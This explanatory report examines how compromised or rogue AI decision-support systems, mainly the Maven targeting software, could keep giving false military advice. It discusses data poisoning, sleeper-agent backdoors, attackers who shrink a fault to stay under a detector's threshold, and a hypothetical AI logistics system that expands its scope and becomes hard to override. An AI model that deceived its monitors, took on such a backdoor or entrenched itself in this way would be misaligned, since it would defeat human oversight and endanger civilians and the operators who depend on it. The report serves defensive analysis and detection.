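# Persistent Spurious Outputs from a Compromised AI System in Military Decision Support

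## How AI advice reaches a military decision and how it can stay wrong

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse information and recommend options to a person, who then makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to identify targets, combine reports from many sensors into one picture, compare plans and plan the movement of supplies. Although the software does not fire weapons, its recommendations shape what a commander sees and chooses from, so a false one can do harm even when everyone involved follows the rules.

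A spurious output looks valid but is not supported by the facts or does not serve the operators' intent. A compromised system produces such outputs because an adversary altered it, its data or software became corrupted, or it contains a rogue model, which acts on aims its developers and operators did not intend. No public record describes a fielded military AI system that misled its users for long because someone had secretly subverted it or its model had gone rogue. The available evidence comes from laboratories, civilian networks and older military equipment, and it applies only partly to military AI.

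*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates computerised decision support to the 1970s, when specialists built the systems by hand from decision trees. Developers now train them on data, and many include a language model that drafts briefings and answers questions in plain English.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. A Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to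 all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Anthropic's Claude was the first language model inside Maven. The Pentagon replaced it after a dispute over contract terms, and by September Maven's users were working with ChatGPT and Grok, according to an official interviewed in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Each model fails in its own ways, as Scientific American pointed out, and operators learn these over months of use. When a new model arrives, what they learned about finding the old model's faults is out of date.

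Maven's largest known use came in the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The reports agree on the campaign's size but differ on how much of the target list came from the software. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, repeated that figure in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

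Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. They link to the Washington Post, which, according to The Decoder's summary, reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities. A source who knew Claude's military uses told CBS News that its main task was sifting and summarising intelligence reports. It is safest to read the figures of 1,000 and 13,000 as counts of targets struck in a campaign that relied on Maven. There is no public figure for how many of those targets the system first suggested.

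Other armed forces have comparable tools. Israel used several in Gaza. One could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously, according to a former chief of staff cited by Tech Brew. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine its face-recognition system, according to Wood and colleagues. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) lists Russia and China among the countries adopting decision-support systems.

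### One target, from sensor to approval

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a worked example consistent with what is publicly known about Maven. Satellite images show concealed vehicles at a site. Intercepted calls between enemy commanders and social media posts from people living nearby corroborate the images. Databases supply background, such as what the surrounding buildings are and where friendly units are. (Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS.) Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the imagery with a yellow box, and analysts review the labels. The software then combines everything on a single map, and a language model summarises reports and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

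This produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. In the memo's example, an analyst picks the vehicles and asks for ways to strike them. The software pairs aircraft or missiles with munitions and compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The vehicles then prepare to leave, so the analyst asks for options that use only what is already in the area. The only munition available there has a larger blast radius, which changes the estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. According to Klare, Maven can review the damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes.

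An older human procedure surrounds the software. The Joint Chiefs of Staff teach a targeting cycle that runs from the commander's objectives through target development and an analysis of available weapons to the commander's decision. Within target development, staff nominate, vet, validate, list and prioritise, and they keep a separate list of restricted targets, steps that the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* sets out. Put together, the software and the procedure give these openings for error and these chances to stop it:

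| Stage | How false information can enter | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | An adversary spoofs a sensor or plants posts; a database keeps an outdated record | Staff who compare sensors or maintain the database |
| Labelling | A vision model mislabels an object or leaves it unmarked | An analyst who looks at the image itself |
| Fusion and summary | The software merges records of different objects; a summary drops a doubt | An analyst who opens the original reports |
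| Ranking | Priority, confidence or estimated civilian harm is wrong | Staff who vet and validate the target |
| Strike options | A friendly unit's position or a blast radius is wrong | Weapons specialists and the military lawyer |
| Approval | Earlier errors arrive inside a finished recommendation | The commander |
| Damage assessment | A misread image confirms a false target | Analysts with a separate source, such as a report from the ground |

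The seven rows are not independent checks. The lawyer who considers the surrounding buildings and the commander who approves the strike may both be looking at the same fused map. If a building is wrongly listed in a database as a barracks, each later reviewer receives that as background information. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes the same dependence in planning ground manoeuvre. Staff assess the enemy, predict what the enemy will do, then build their own plan on that prediction, so an early mistake affects every later step. The argument is based on doctrine, without measurements, but its logic seems sound.

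Omissions are harder to catch than false alarms. An analyst can examine a yellow box drawn by the model and reject it, but nothing draws attention to a vehicle that the model failed to mark. Analysts also cannot review all the imagery themselves. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

The number of reviewers has also fallen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the efficiency of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The published comparison does not cover how many planted errors either cell would have caught. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, so a small team that no longer has to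 gather data might examine each target more closely.

Whether spurious outputs are caught depends largely on whether commanders spend the time AI saves on checking or on more targets. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. The Iran figures average about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many people work in parallel and can vet planned targets long before a war. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a public assurance from Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This protects against a spurious output only if the person deciding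 has some other way of knowing the truth.

Damage assessment is the main source of ground-truth feedback, meaning reliable information received after a recommendation about whether it was right. But an image taken after a strike can show that a building collapsed, and often can't show who was using it. If the same software reads the damage reports and writes the next target list, it can treat an earlier error as a success.

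### Attack, accident and rogue model

Rosen and Anderson-Samways divide the technical failures into those an adversary causes and those that arise without one. An adversary can plant false or crafted material in the data a model learns from or looks up, which is called data poisoning. It can feed the system misleading inputs during operations, such as spoofed sensor data. It can also tamper with the model so that it behaves normally in testing but works against its operators when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The memo calls such models sleeper agents, and the hidden behaviour is more generally called a backdoor. In one of the memo's examples, a system targets allied forces once the trigger conditions hold.

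The memo mentions accidental corruption only briefly, in its introduction, as "corrupt or outdated data", but it is the easiest kind to cause. A clerk failing to update a record is enough, and outdated maps are the reported explanation for the US strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war.

Misalignment covers the failures that involve no attacker or bad record. Developers may reward a slightly wrong objective, so that the model learns, for example, to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. A model rewarded for consistency with doctrine may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly. A model may also understate civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission, or lean towards escalation because it brings tactical gains. None of this requires malice, since a model's "aim" here means only the result that its outputs consistently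 favour.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim only that researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models and that the failures could plausibly affect military systems. Different causes can produce the same output, which is a problem for the user because each cause needs a different repair. A school may be on a target list because of an old map, a planted record or a model with a skewed objective. Correcting the record is enough if the cause is an old map. If the model learned from poisoned data, the correction removes only that error, and the fault returns with the next target. The causes also stay hidden for different reasons. An attacker can plan to conceal the tampering and change methods when defenders respond, while an outdated record goes unnoticed because no one has a reason to look at it.

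### Constant, growing and triggered faults

The pattern of a fault over time matters as much as its cause. Suppose the software estimates civilian harm for each strike and has a constant bias, so its estimates are 20 percent too low from the first day. Comparing this month's figures with last month's won't reveal the bias, because both contain it. Only comparison with an outside standard will.

An error can start near zero and grow too slowly for anyone to notice from one day to the next. If estimates slip by a tenth of a percentage point a day, they will be 18 points too low after six months. Comparing them with an old baseline can reveal the error, but not if the team keeps resetting the baseline to match recent performance.

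A triggered fault leaves almost all outputs correct. If the trigger is present in one case in a thousand, at 340 targets a day it would appear about once every three days, and the system's average accuracy would hardly change. A backdoor is a triggered fault that someone planted deliberately, but a model that does well until the enemy changes tactics behaves much the same way without any tampering.

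### From the first false output to the end of reliance

Fault duration is the time from the first spurious output until people stop relying on such outputs. It has four stages: the fault begins, someone notices, someone finds the cause, and reliance ends. The time between them adds up simply:

fault duration = detection delay + time to find the cause + time to end reliance

The fault's duration is measured from the first spurious output, so the time a backdoor sits unused in a model doesn't count, even if it is a year. Noticing the fault means recognising that the system is faulty. An analyst who rejects one odd recommendation and moves on has not done this, and automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, makes even that rejection less likely. Reliance can also end before anyone knows the cause, as when a commander suspends the system on suspicion,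 which is the quickest way to limit the fault's duration.

Switching the software off may not be enough, because its outputs remain in other documents. Defense One (2026) describes how US planners turn a target database into a war plan, and the war plan into the orders that tell aircrews what to strike. A false entry copied into those orders can persist without the system that produced it. Replacing the system can also be slow. The Pentagon banned Claude at the end of February 2026, for reasons unrelated to any hidden fault, but kept using it in the Iran war while it waited for a substitute. Reports that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, among them Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), appeared in early October.

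In *Signals in the Noise*, a paper on using public sources to detect AI systems outside human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical defence ministry that gives an AI system control over military logistics after little adversarial testing. The system has access to inventories, procurement, transport and budgets, and it optimises hard for efficiency. It begins to reroute supplies based on its own threat assessments and to make purchases that depart from what commanders intended. When people question it, its justifications satisfy them. Over six months the supply chains shift until overriding the system would disrupt operations. The ministry discovers the weakness only in combat, when forward positions run short of supplies and it cannot undo the dependencies quickly.

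In the terms used above, this is a rogue model with a slowly growing error. Bollinger and colleagues invented the six-month period, which covers only the build-up of the dependencies. The imagined fault lasts longer, since it is discovered at some later, unstated date. Identifying the responsible system takes no time, because everyone knows which one runs the logistics and all its access is authorised. But at no point does its efficient behaviour start to look like a fault to the ministry. Bollinger and colleagues suggest watching for purchases that concentrate on fewer suppliers, budgets that depart from stated strategy, and contract changes that gradually widen the system's scope. They have had no confirmed case on which to test these signs, and a ministry at war would probably classify many of the records.

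They also judge that the scenario needs no capability that AI systems lack today. The setting, at least, is close to what already exists. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported in September that, by Stanley's count, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. At the conference that Harper covered that month, Stanley said that the Pentagon was working to integrate its supply chains and logistics all the way back to procurement.

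## What theory says about the time needed to find a hidden fault

The statistical theory of detection delay is called quickest change detection. It began in factory quality control, where an inspector measures items one after another and wants to know as soon as possible when a machine has gone out of adjustment. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the theory's elements: a stream of observations, an unknown moment at which their statistical pattern changes, and an observer who has to decide when to raise the alarm.

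For an AI decision-support system, the observations are recommendations that someone has compared with what turned out to be true and recorded as right or wrong. Suppose a healthy system is wrong 5 percent of the time, and at some unknown moment a fault raises the rate to 8 percent. No single result can reveal this, because wrong recommendations occur both before and after the change. An observer who waits for more than a small cluster of errors before raising the alarm will suspend a healthy system less often but will find a real fault later.

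### The CUSUM rule and the delay formula

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running score, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, and updating it after each check:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio)

The observer calculates the log-likelihood ratio by dividing the probability of the latest result under the new error rate by its probability under the old one and taking the natural logarithm. In the example, a wrong recommendation adds ln(0.08/0.05), or 0.47, to the score, and a right one subtracts 0.03. The score can't fall below zero, so later errors don't have to offset a long good record. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. Older control charts were slow to reveal small changes because they used each measurement alone.

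While the system is healthy, the score keeps sinking back towards zero. After the change it climbs, by an average amount per check that statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, of the new error distribution from the old. It measures how easily the two can be told apart:

D = 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.05) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.95) ≈ 0.0081

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the observer will tolerate. Let γ be the mean number of checks between false alarms when nothing is wrong. In 1971 Gary Lorden asked which rule gives the shortest delay in the worst case, when the fault begins at the least convenient moment after the least helpful run of results. He was the first to treat the problem this way, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. He showed that for large γ the least worst-case delay, counted in checks, is roughly

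ln(γ) / D

and that CUSUM attains it. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, and not just in the limit. No cleverer reading of the same results would do better in the worst case.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each check after the change supplies D units on average, and the observer must collect ln(γ) units before stopping. The paper applies this to language models that start to make things up, where a signal made of 33 measurements supplies about 3.5 units per word fragment. At γ = 100, the theoretical minimum delay is therefore 1.3 fragments. A right-or-wrong verdict supplies about 1/430 as much evidence. Richer signals could therefore shorten the delay greatly, provided that the fault shows up in them, which an adversary will try to prevent.

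### From checks to days

With γ = 10,000, finding the fault in the example takes 9.21/0.0081, or about 1,140 checked outcomes. If the system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, that takes 11 days when staff check 10 percent of them and 114 days when they check 1 percent. The fault adds 30 wrong recommendations a day, for a total of about 340 in the first case and 3,400 in the second.

These figures are cautious, because ln(γ)/D is only the leading term of the answer. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give a finer approximation, which they prove exact in the limit where γ grows and the change shrinks. If h is the alarm threshold and D′ is the divergence of the old distribution from the new, then

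mean time to a false alarm ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D′

mean detection delay ≈ (e^−h + h − 1) / D

In the example, h is about 4.3 and the delay is about 410 checks, which takes 4 days with 10 percent checked and 41 days with 1 percent. Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay further. At 10 checks a day, γ = 10,000 means one false alarm every 1,000 days. A commander who accepted one every 100 days would cut the delay from 41 days to 18.

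If each target in the Iran campaign, about 340 a day, counts as one recommendation, checking 1 percent of them would have produced about 130 results in the whole campaign, too few to expect an alarm. Checking 10 percent would have raised an alarm around day 12 on the finer estimate, or day 34 on the cautious one.

The calculation also assumes that the system was free of faults at the start, so it can't reveal a constant bias that was already there when staff measured the 5 percent baseline. It also assumes that the observer knows how bad the fault will be. A score tuned to detect a rise from 5 to 8 percent climbs on average only if the true error rate exceeds 6.4 percent. At 6 percent it drifts downwards on average, and only a chance cluster of errors sets off the alarm.

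The theory also assumes that errors are independent, but one outdated map can cause twenty bad recommendations in an afternoon. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, measured the effect of such clustering on two standard data sets. In the electricity data, the estimated error rate had nine times the variance that independent errors would give, while the airline delay data showed almost no such effect. When errors cluster, the observer must raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and so takes longer to detect the fault.

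### A fault that waits for a trigger

If the fault affects 1 recommendation in 10,000 and auditors check 1 percent at random, the chance that a given recommendation is both spurious and audited is one in a million. Auditors therefore see their first spurious recommendation, on average, after a million recommendations, or 1,000 days. By then the system has issued about 100 spurious recommendations.

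The average hides a wide spread. After 1,000 days there is still a 37 percent chance that the auditors have met no instance at all, and to be 95 percent sure of meeting one they need about 3,000 days. Prati and de Faria give a general formula for this. If a fraction p of cases is of the rare kind, auditors check a fraction b, and each verdict takes as long as Δ further cases to arrive, then the chance that the last W cases contain no verified instance is

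(1 − p × b)^(W − Δ)

In the example, a full year of audits has a 69 percent chance of containing no instance of the fault. If verdicts arrive 60 days late, this rises to 74 percent. A fault that appears in bursts is even easier to miss. In one simulation, a rare class made up about 8 percent of cases, so a window of 60 cases should have missed it less than 1 percent of the time. Because the class arrived in bursts, the window missed it 58 percent of the time. A trigger tied to one enemy unit or one stretch of coast would probably come in bursts too.

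CUSUM does not help here, because the overall error rate rises only from 5 percent to about 5.01 percent, and Ramtin and colleagues show that for changes this small, real alarms come no sooner than false ones. Auditors may also check a triggered output without recognizing it. By day 1,000 they have checked 10,000 recommendations and found about 500 ordinary errors, and they may count the triggered output as one more unless someone sees that it differs in kind. The expected wait for the first piece of evidence is therefore 1,000 days, and recognizing it may take longer. The wait is inversely proportional to the share of recommendations audited, so if staff checked every one, they would find the first instance after about ten days.

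In a short war, a campaign of 13,000 targets would contain one or two such outputs, and an audit of 1 percent of the targets would have about a 1 percent chance of including one.

### What an adversary gains by restraint

An adversary who knows that someone is counting errors can cause fewer of them. Ramtin and colleagues study an attacker who knows γ and makes the change smaller as the detector becomes stricter. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ when the change is fixed, but it grows in proportion to γ against this attacker. They call this proportional growth covertness.

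An attacker who shows restraint does less harm per day, but whether the total harm is also smaller depends on how much longer the fault lasts. The table applies the finer formula to the running example, with γ = 10,000, 1,000 recommendations a day and 1 percent of them checked.

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Mean checks before the alarm | Days | Extra wrong recommendations per day | Total by the alarm |
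|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 8% | 410 | 41 | 30 | 1,240 |
| 6% | 1,650 | 165 | 10 | 1,650 |
| 5.5% | 3,240 | 324 | 5 | 1,620 |

The total rises as the fault gets smaller, then levels off. Ramtin and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad family of damage measures, total damage is greatest at the border of covertness, where γ times the divergence is neither large nor close to zero. Below that border, the attacker does less harm without gaining much time. Each row of the table assumes a score tuned to exactly that fault. No real observer could achieve this, so small faults would go undetected for longer than the table shows.

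Counting all errors equally is also crude, because a single one of 100 spurious outputs in 1,000 days could send a convoy into an ambush. An attacker who can choose which recommendations to corrupt needs only a few. But that control requires considerable knowledge of the target system and its audits, and someone who plants false records in a public source has little control over how many errors follow. A rogue model with a slight skew could stay hidden just as long without planning to, since the calculation doesn't depend on intent.

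### Late, mistaken and selective outcomes

So far every check has given a prompt and correct verdict on a randomly chosen recommendation. In war few would.

If correct and incorrect recommendations take equally long to verify, damage assessment that takes 30 days adds 30 days to the detection delay. Delay does more harm when one kind of verdict tends to arrive first. Secondary explosions at an ammunition store confirm a correct recommendation within minutes, while it may take weeks to learn that a flattened house held only a family. Until then the system appears more accurate than it is, and Prati and de Faria found that their statistical correction for missing verdicts only partly removed such a bias. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier with an alarm set to go off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell more than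 5 percent below its baseline. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when outcomes were known immediately, but when they were delayed by months to years, as is realistic in that field, it had not gone off by the end of the simulation.

Mistaken verdicts make it harder to distinguish a faulty system from a healthy one. Suppose assessors get 10 percent of outcomes wrong at random, in both directions. The observed error rate then rises from 14 to 16.4 percent instead of from 5 to 8, and the delay grows from about 410 checks to about 1,000. Mistakes are more dangerous when they follow the system's own errors, as when the same software also reads the damage reports. In the extreme case, the observed error rate never changes, D is zero, and checking cannot detect the fault.

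The hardest problem is that people learn outcomes mainly for the recommendations they followed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court wants to know whether a risk score predicts who will fail to appear for trial, but it can observe this only for defendants whom a judge released. The judge may also have noticed something that is not in the file, so the released defendants may not be a fair sample even of people with the same score. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that in such cases the data may yield only a range for an algorithm's performance. A single figure requires further assumptions, including that, among cases with the same recorded information, whether an outcome is missing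 is unrelated to what it would have been.

A targeting staff faces the same problem as the judge. When analysts reject a proposed target, usually nobody finds out whether it was real. If they reject the recommendations that look odd, the error rate among approved strikes will be lower than the system's true error rate, and a fault that produces odd-looking targets will barely show up in the strike results. Those results also don't show whether the system was right to leave other vehicles unmarked.

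The closest study of what this does to CUSUM comes from medicine. Doctors treat the patients whom a model rates as high-risk, and the treatment changes the outcome that the model predicted, so only untreated patients show whether the prediction was right. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) simulated monitoring that used only untreated patients, and varied how much doctors trusted the model. More trust substantially lengthened the delay in detecting a decline concentrated among high-risk patients, because doctors treated the patients whose outcomes would have revealed it. Trust made little difference when the decline affected low- and high-risk patients alike. A strike resembles treatment because it can destroy the evidence that would show whether the system was right.

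Feng and colleagues also found that if the selection distorts the results by the same amount throughout, the distortion cancels out when the observer compares one period with another. A constant distortion is plausible in a hospital with settled habits, but much less so for a military staff whose trust in the software and time for each target change with the pace of the fighting. In the simulations, a change in doctors' behaviour that coincided with the model's decline cut the chance of detection by 30 percent.

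Random audits avoid selection bias because chance alone decides which recommendations staff check. Their only drawback is the small sample. But nobody can strike a rejected target to see what was there, so a wartime audit would have to examine evidence instead. For example, a separate team could review the original images and reports for a random share of all recommendations, including the rejected ones. To catch omissions, the team would also need a random share of the raw imagery. All the studies behind this advice come from civilian settings, where outcomes are easier to establish than in a war zone, so the delays they report are probably shorter than those in wartime.

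### Backdoors that no inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings inspectors can't find a planted fault before a system enters service, which makes slow detection in use matter more. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, say in the last digits of the amount.

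They proved two results, which differ in what the inspector can see. One applies to any model, but only if the inspector is limited to submitting inputs and reading outputs. The altered model checks each input for a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and changes its answer when it finds one. No feasible amount of computation will find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. Someone who has seen triggered inputs still can't make a new one. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and most of modern computing relies on the same assumption.

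The other result holds even when the inspector has the complete model and its training data, but it covers only two simple designs: models built on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can then tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and, for the network, a problem called planted clique are as hard as cryptographers believe.

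Later work has both weakened and extended this. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice version an attacker without the secret key can do better than one who has it. They construct a backdoor for deep networks that no test can reliably find, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which an attacker could use to hide an object from a classifier. The construction requires a fixed random first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the 2022 method to modern image classifiers. In a test on images of blood cells, the trigger worked 96 percent of the time and overall accuracy stayed at 98 percent. In a test on images of everyday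 objects, accuracy fell from 94 to 91 percent, which a buyer with a trustworthy reference model might notice.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Such an attack works only if the training procedure learns the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the full model and equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to install. This held in tests on four language models, where the attack and the recovery both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. Cryptographically protected backdoors are therefore mainly a danger from whoever trains the model or can edit its weights, such as a supplier or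 an intruder at the supplier.

Kaneko's result is less reassuring in practice than in theory because it concerns recovering the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and at the audit rate used above, the first example takes 1,000 days to arrive.

Where their assumptions hold, these theorems rule out clearing a model in advance. Analysts can still find a spurious output by checking it against ground truth. If a backdoored system labels a hospital as a barracks, a visit to the site will reveal the error as readily as it would any other.

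### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since finding such a backdoor may be impossible, Goldwasser and colleagues looked at ways to disable one without finding it. They showed that the signature-based kind can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can break a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows the noise can design around it. A buyer could also demand a mathematical proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed, using random numbers that the buyer provided. This works if the supplier contributes only computing power, but not if the buyer depends on the supplier to decide how to train the model, which is the usual reason for buying one.

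*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not any are present. Its method never gives the model the real question directly. For example, suppose a program that adds numbers is wrong on 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker may have corrupted the answer for one particular x and y, but the program never receives that pair, and it is usually right on random inputs.

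The trick works only if the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern that lets the defender rebuild one answer from others. The 2024 paper proves that it works for quantities close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for yes-or-no questions with a similarly simple structure, such as those that depend on only a few inputs. An estimate of a convoy's fuel needs might qualify, because fuel use is roughly proportional to distance and load. Judging whether a shape under a camouflage net is a missile launcher does not qualify, because nobody can write down how the answer for one image follows from the answers for others.

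A more general analysis, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), considers attackers whose backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Real defenders have limited computing power. For them, defence can be easier than learning the task from scratch, but it becomes impossible once the models are complex enough to contain a program whose workings are hidden.

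## Laboratory experiments on how faults enter a model and survive

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it from the public web. In post-training, they fine-tune it on selected examples and then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. A fault can enter at any stage, and any later stage may weaken or remove it. Researchers study this by deliberately putting faults into models and tracking them through the rest of training. They measure survival in training steps, so their results show which updates and repairs can leave a fault in place, but not how many days it would last in service.

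### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text to supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) tested whether the share matters. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

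The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, it made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

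Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. Gibberish is harmless and about the most conspicuous fault a model could have. An analyst who found it in a briefing would report it the same day. The study shows that a model can learn to link a trigger to a behaviour from very few examples, but not that 250 documents could teach a model to understate civilian harm around one particular town, which would require plausible answers to many different requests. The team also didn't test whether their backdoors survive post-training. When they continued pretraining on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly faded.

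An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined one route that needs no special access, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. When they simulated planting comments, the software that extracts text from web pages kept 72 percent, and the filters that remove poor-quality pages let through 5.5 percent of those. Multiplied together, these figures give a planted comment a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training data. Placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which is within reach of automated commenting software. The estimate rests on one openly published set of filters, and a commercial developer's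 may be stricter. Online adverts didn't work as a route, because the archive doesn't save their content.

### Whether poison survives post-training

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pretraining, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations almost erased the difference, with 54.0 percent for the biased model and 51.3 percent for the clean one. Larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones.

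Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data of three models, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. When the trigger was a company's name in a folder path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test requests. The figure was 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

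Part of the disagreement may come from how each team wrote its poison. Hu and colleagues mostly planted text that stated the rule in plain prose, as a technical manual might. When they planted sample conversations instead, success at the largest size fell from 92.7 to 3.2 percent. The poison in the comment study consisted of questions and answers, which is closer to the sample conversations. The two teams also measured different things. A general preference for Boeing can show up in any conversation, so clean training has many chances to change it, whereas clean training doesn't cover a triggered command at all.

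The well-known figure of 250 documents does not apply to a backdoor that has to survive post-training. A poisoning rate of 0.1 percent required about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the backdoor worked on only 1.4 percent of requests, and in a single training run. If an attacker relied on website comments and 0.13 percent of them reached the training data, placing 2,500 documents would take about 2 million comments, and placing 500,000 would take nearly 400 million.

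### Backdoors that come with the model

A supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, can train a backdoor directly into the model and make it work every time before delivery. Hubinger and colleagues made this problem widely known with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write code with security holes when a trigger was present, then put them through safety training. The behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

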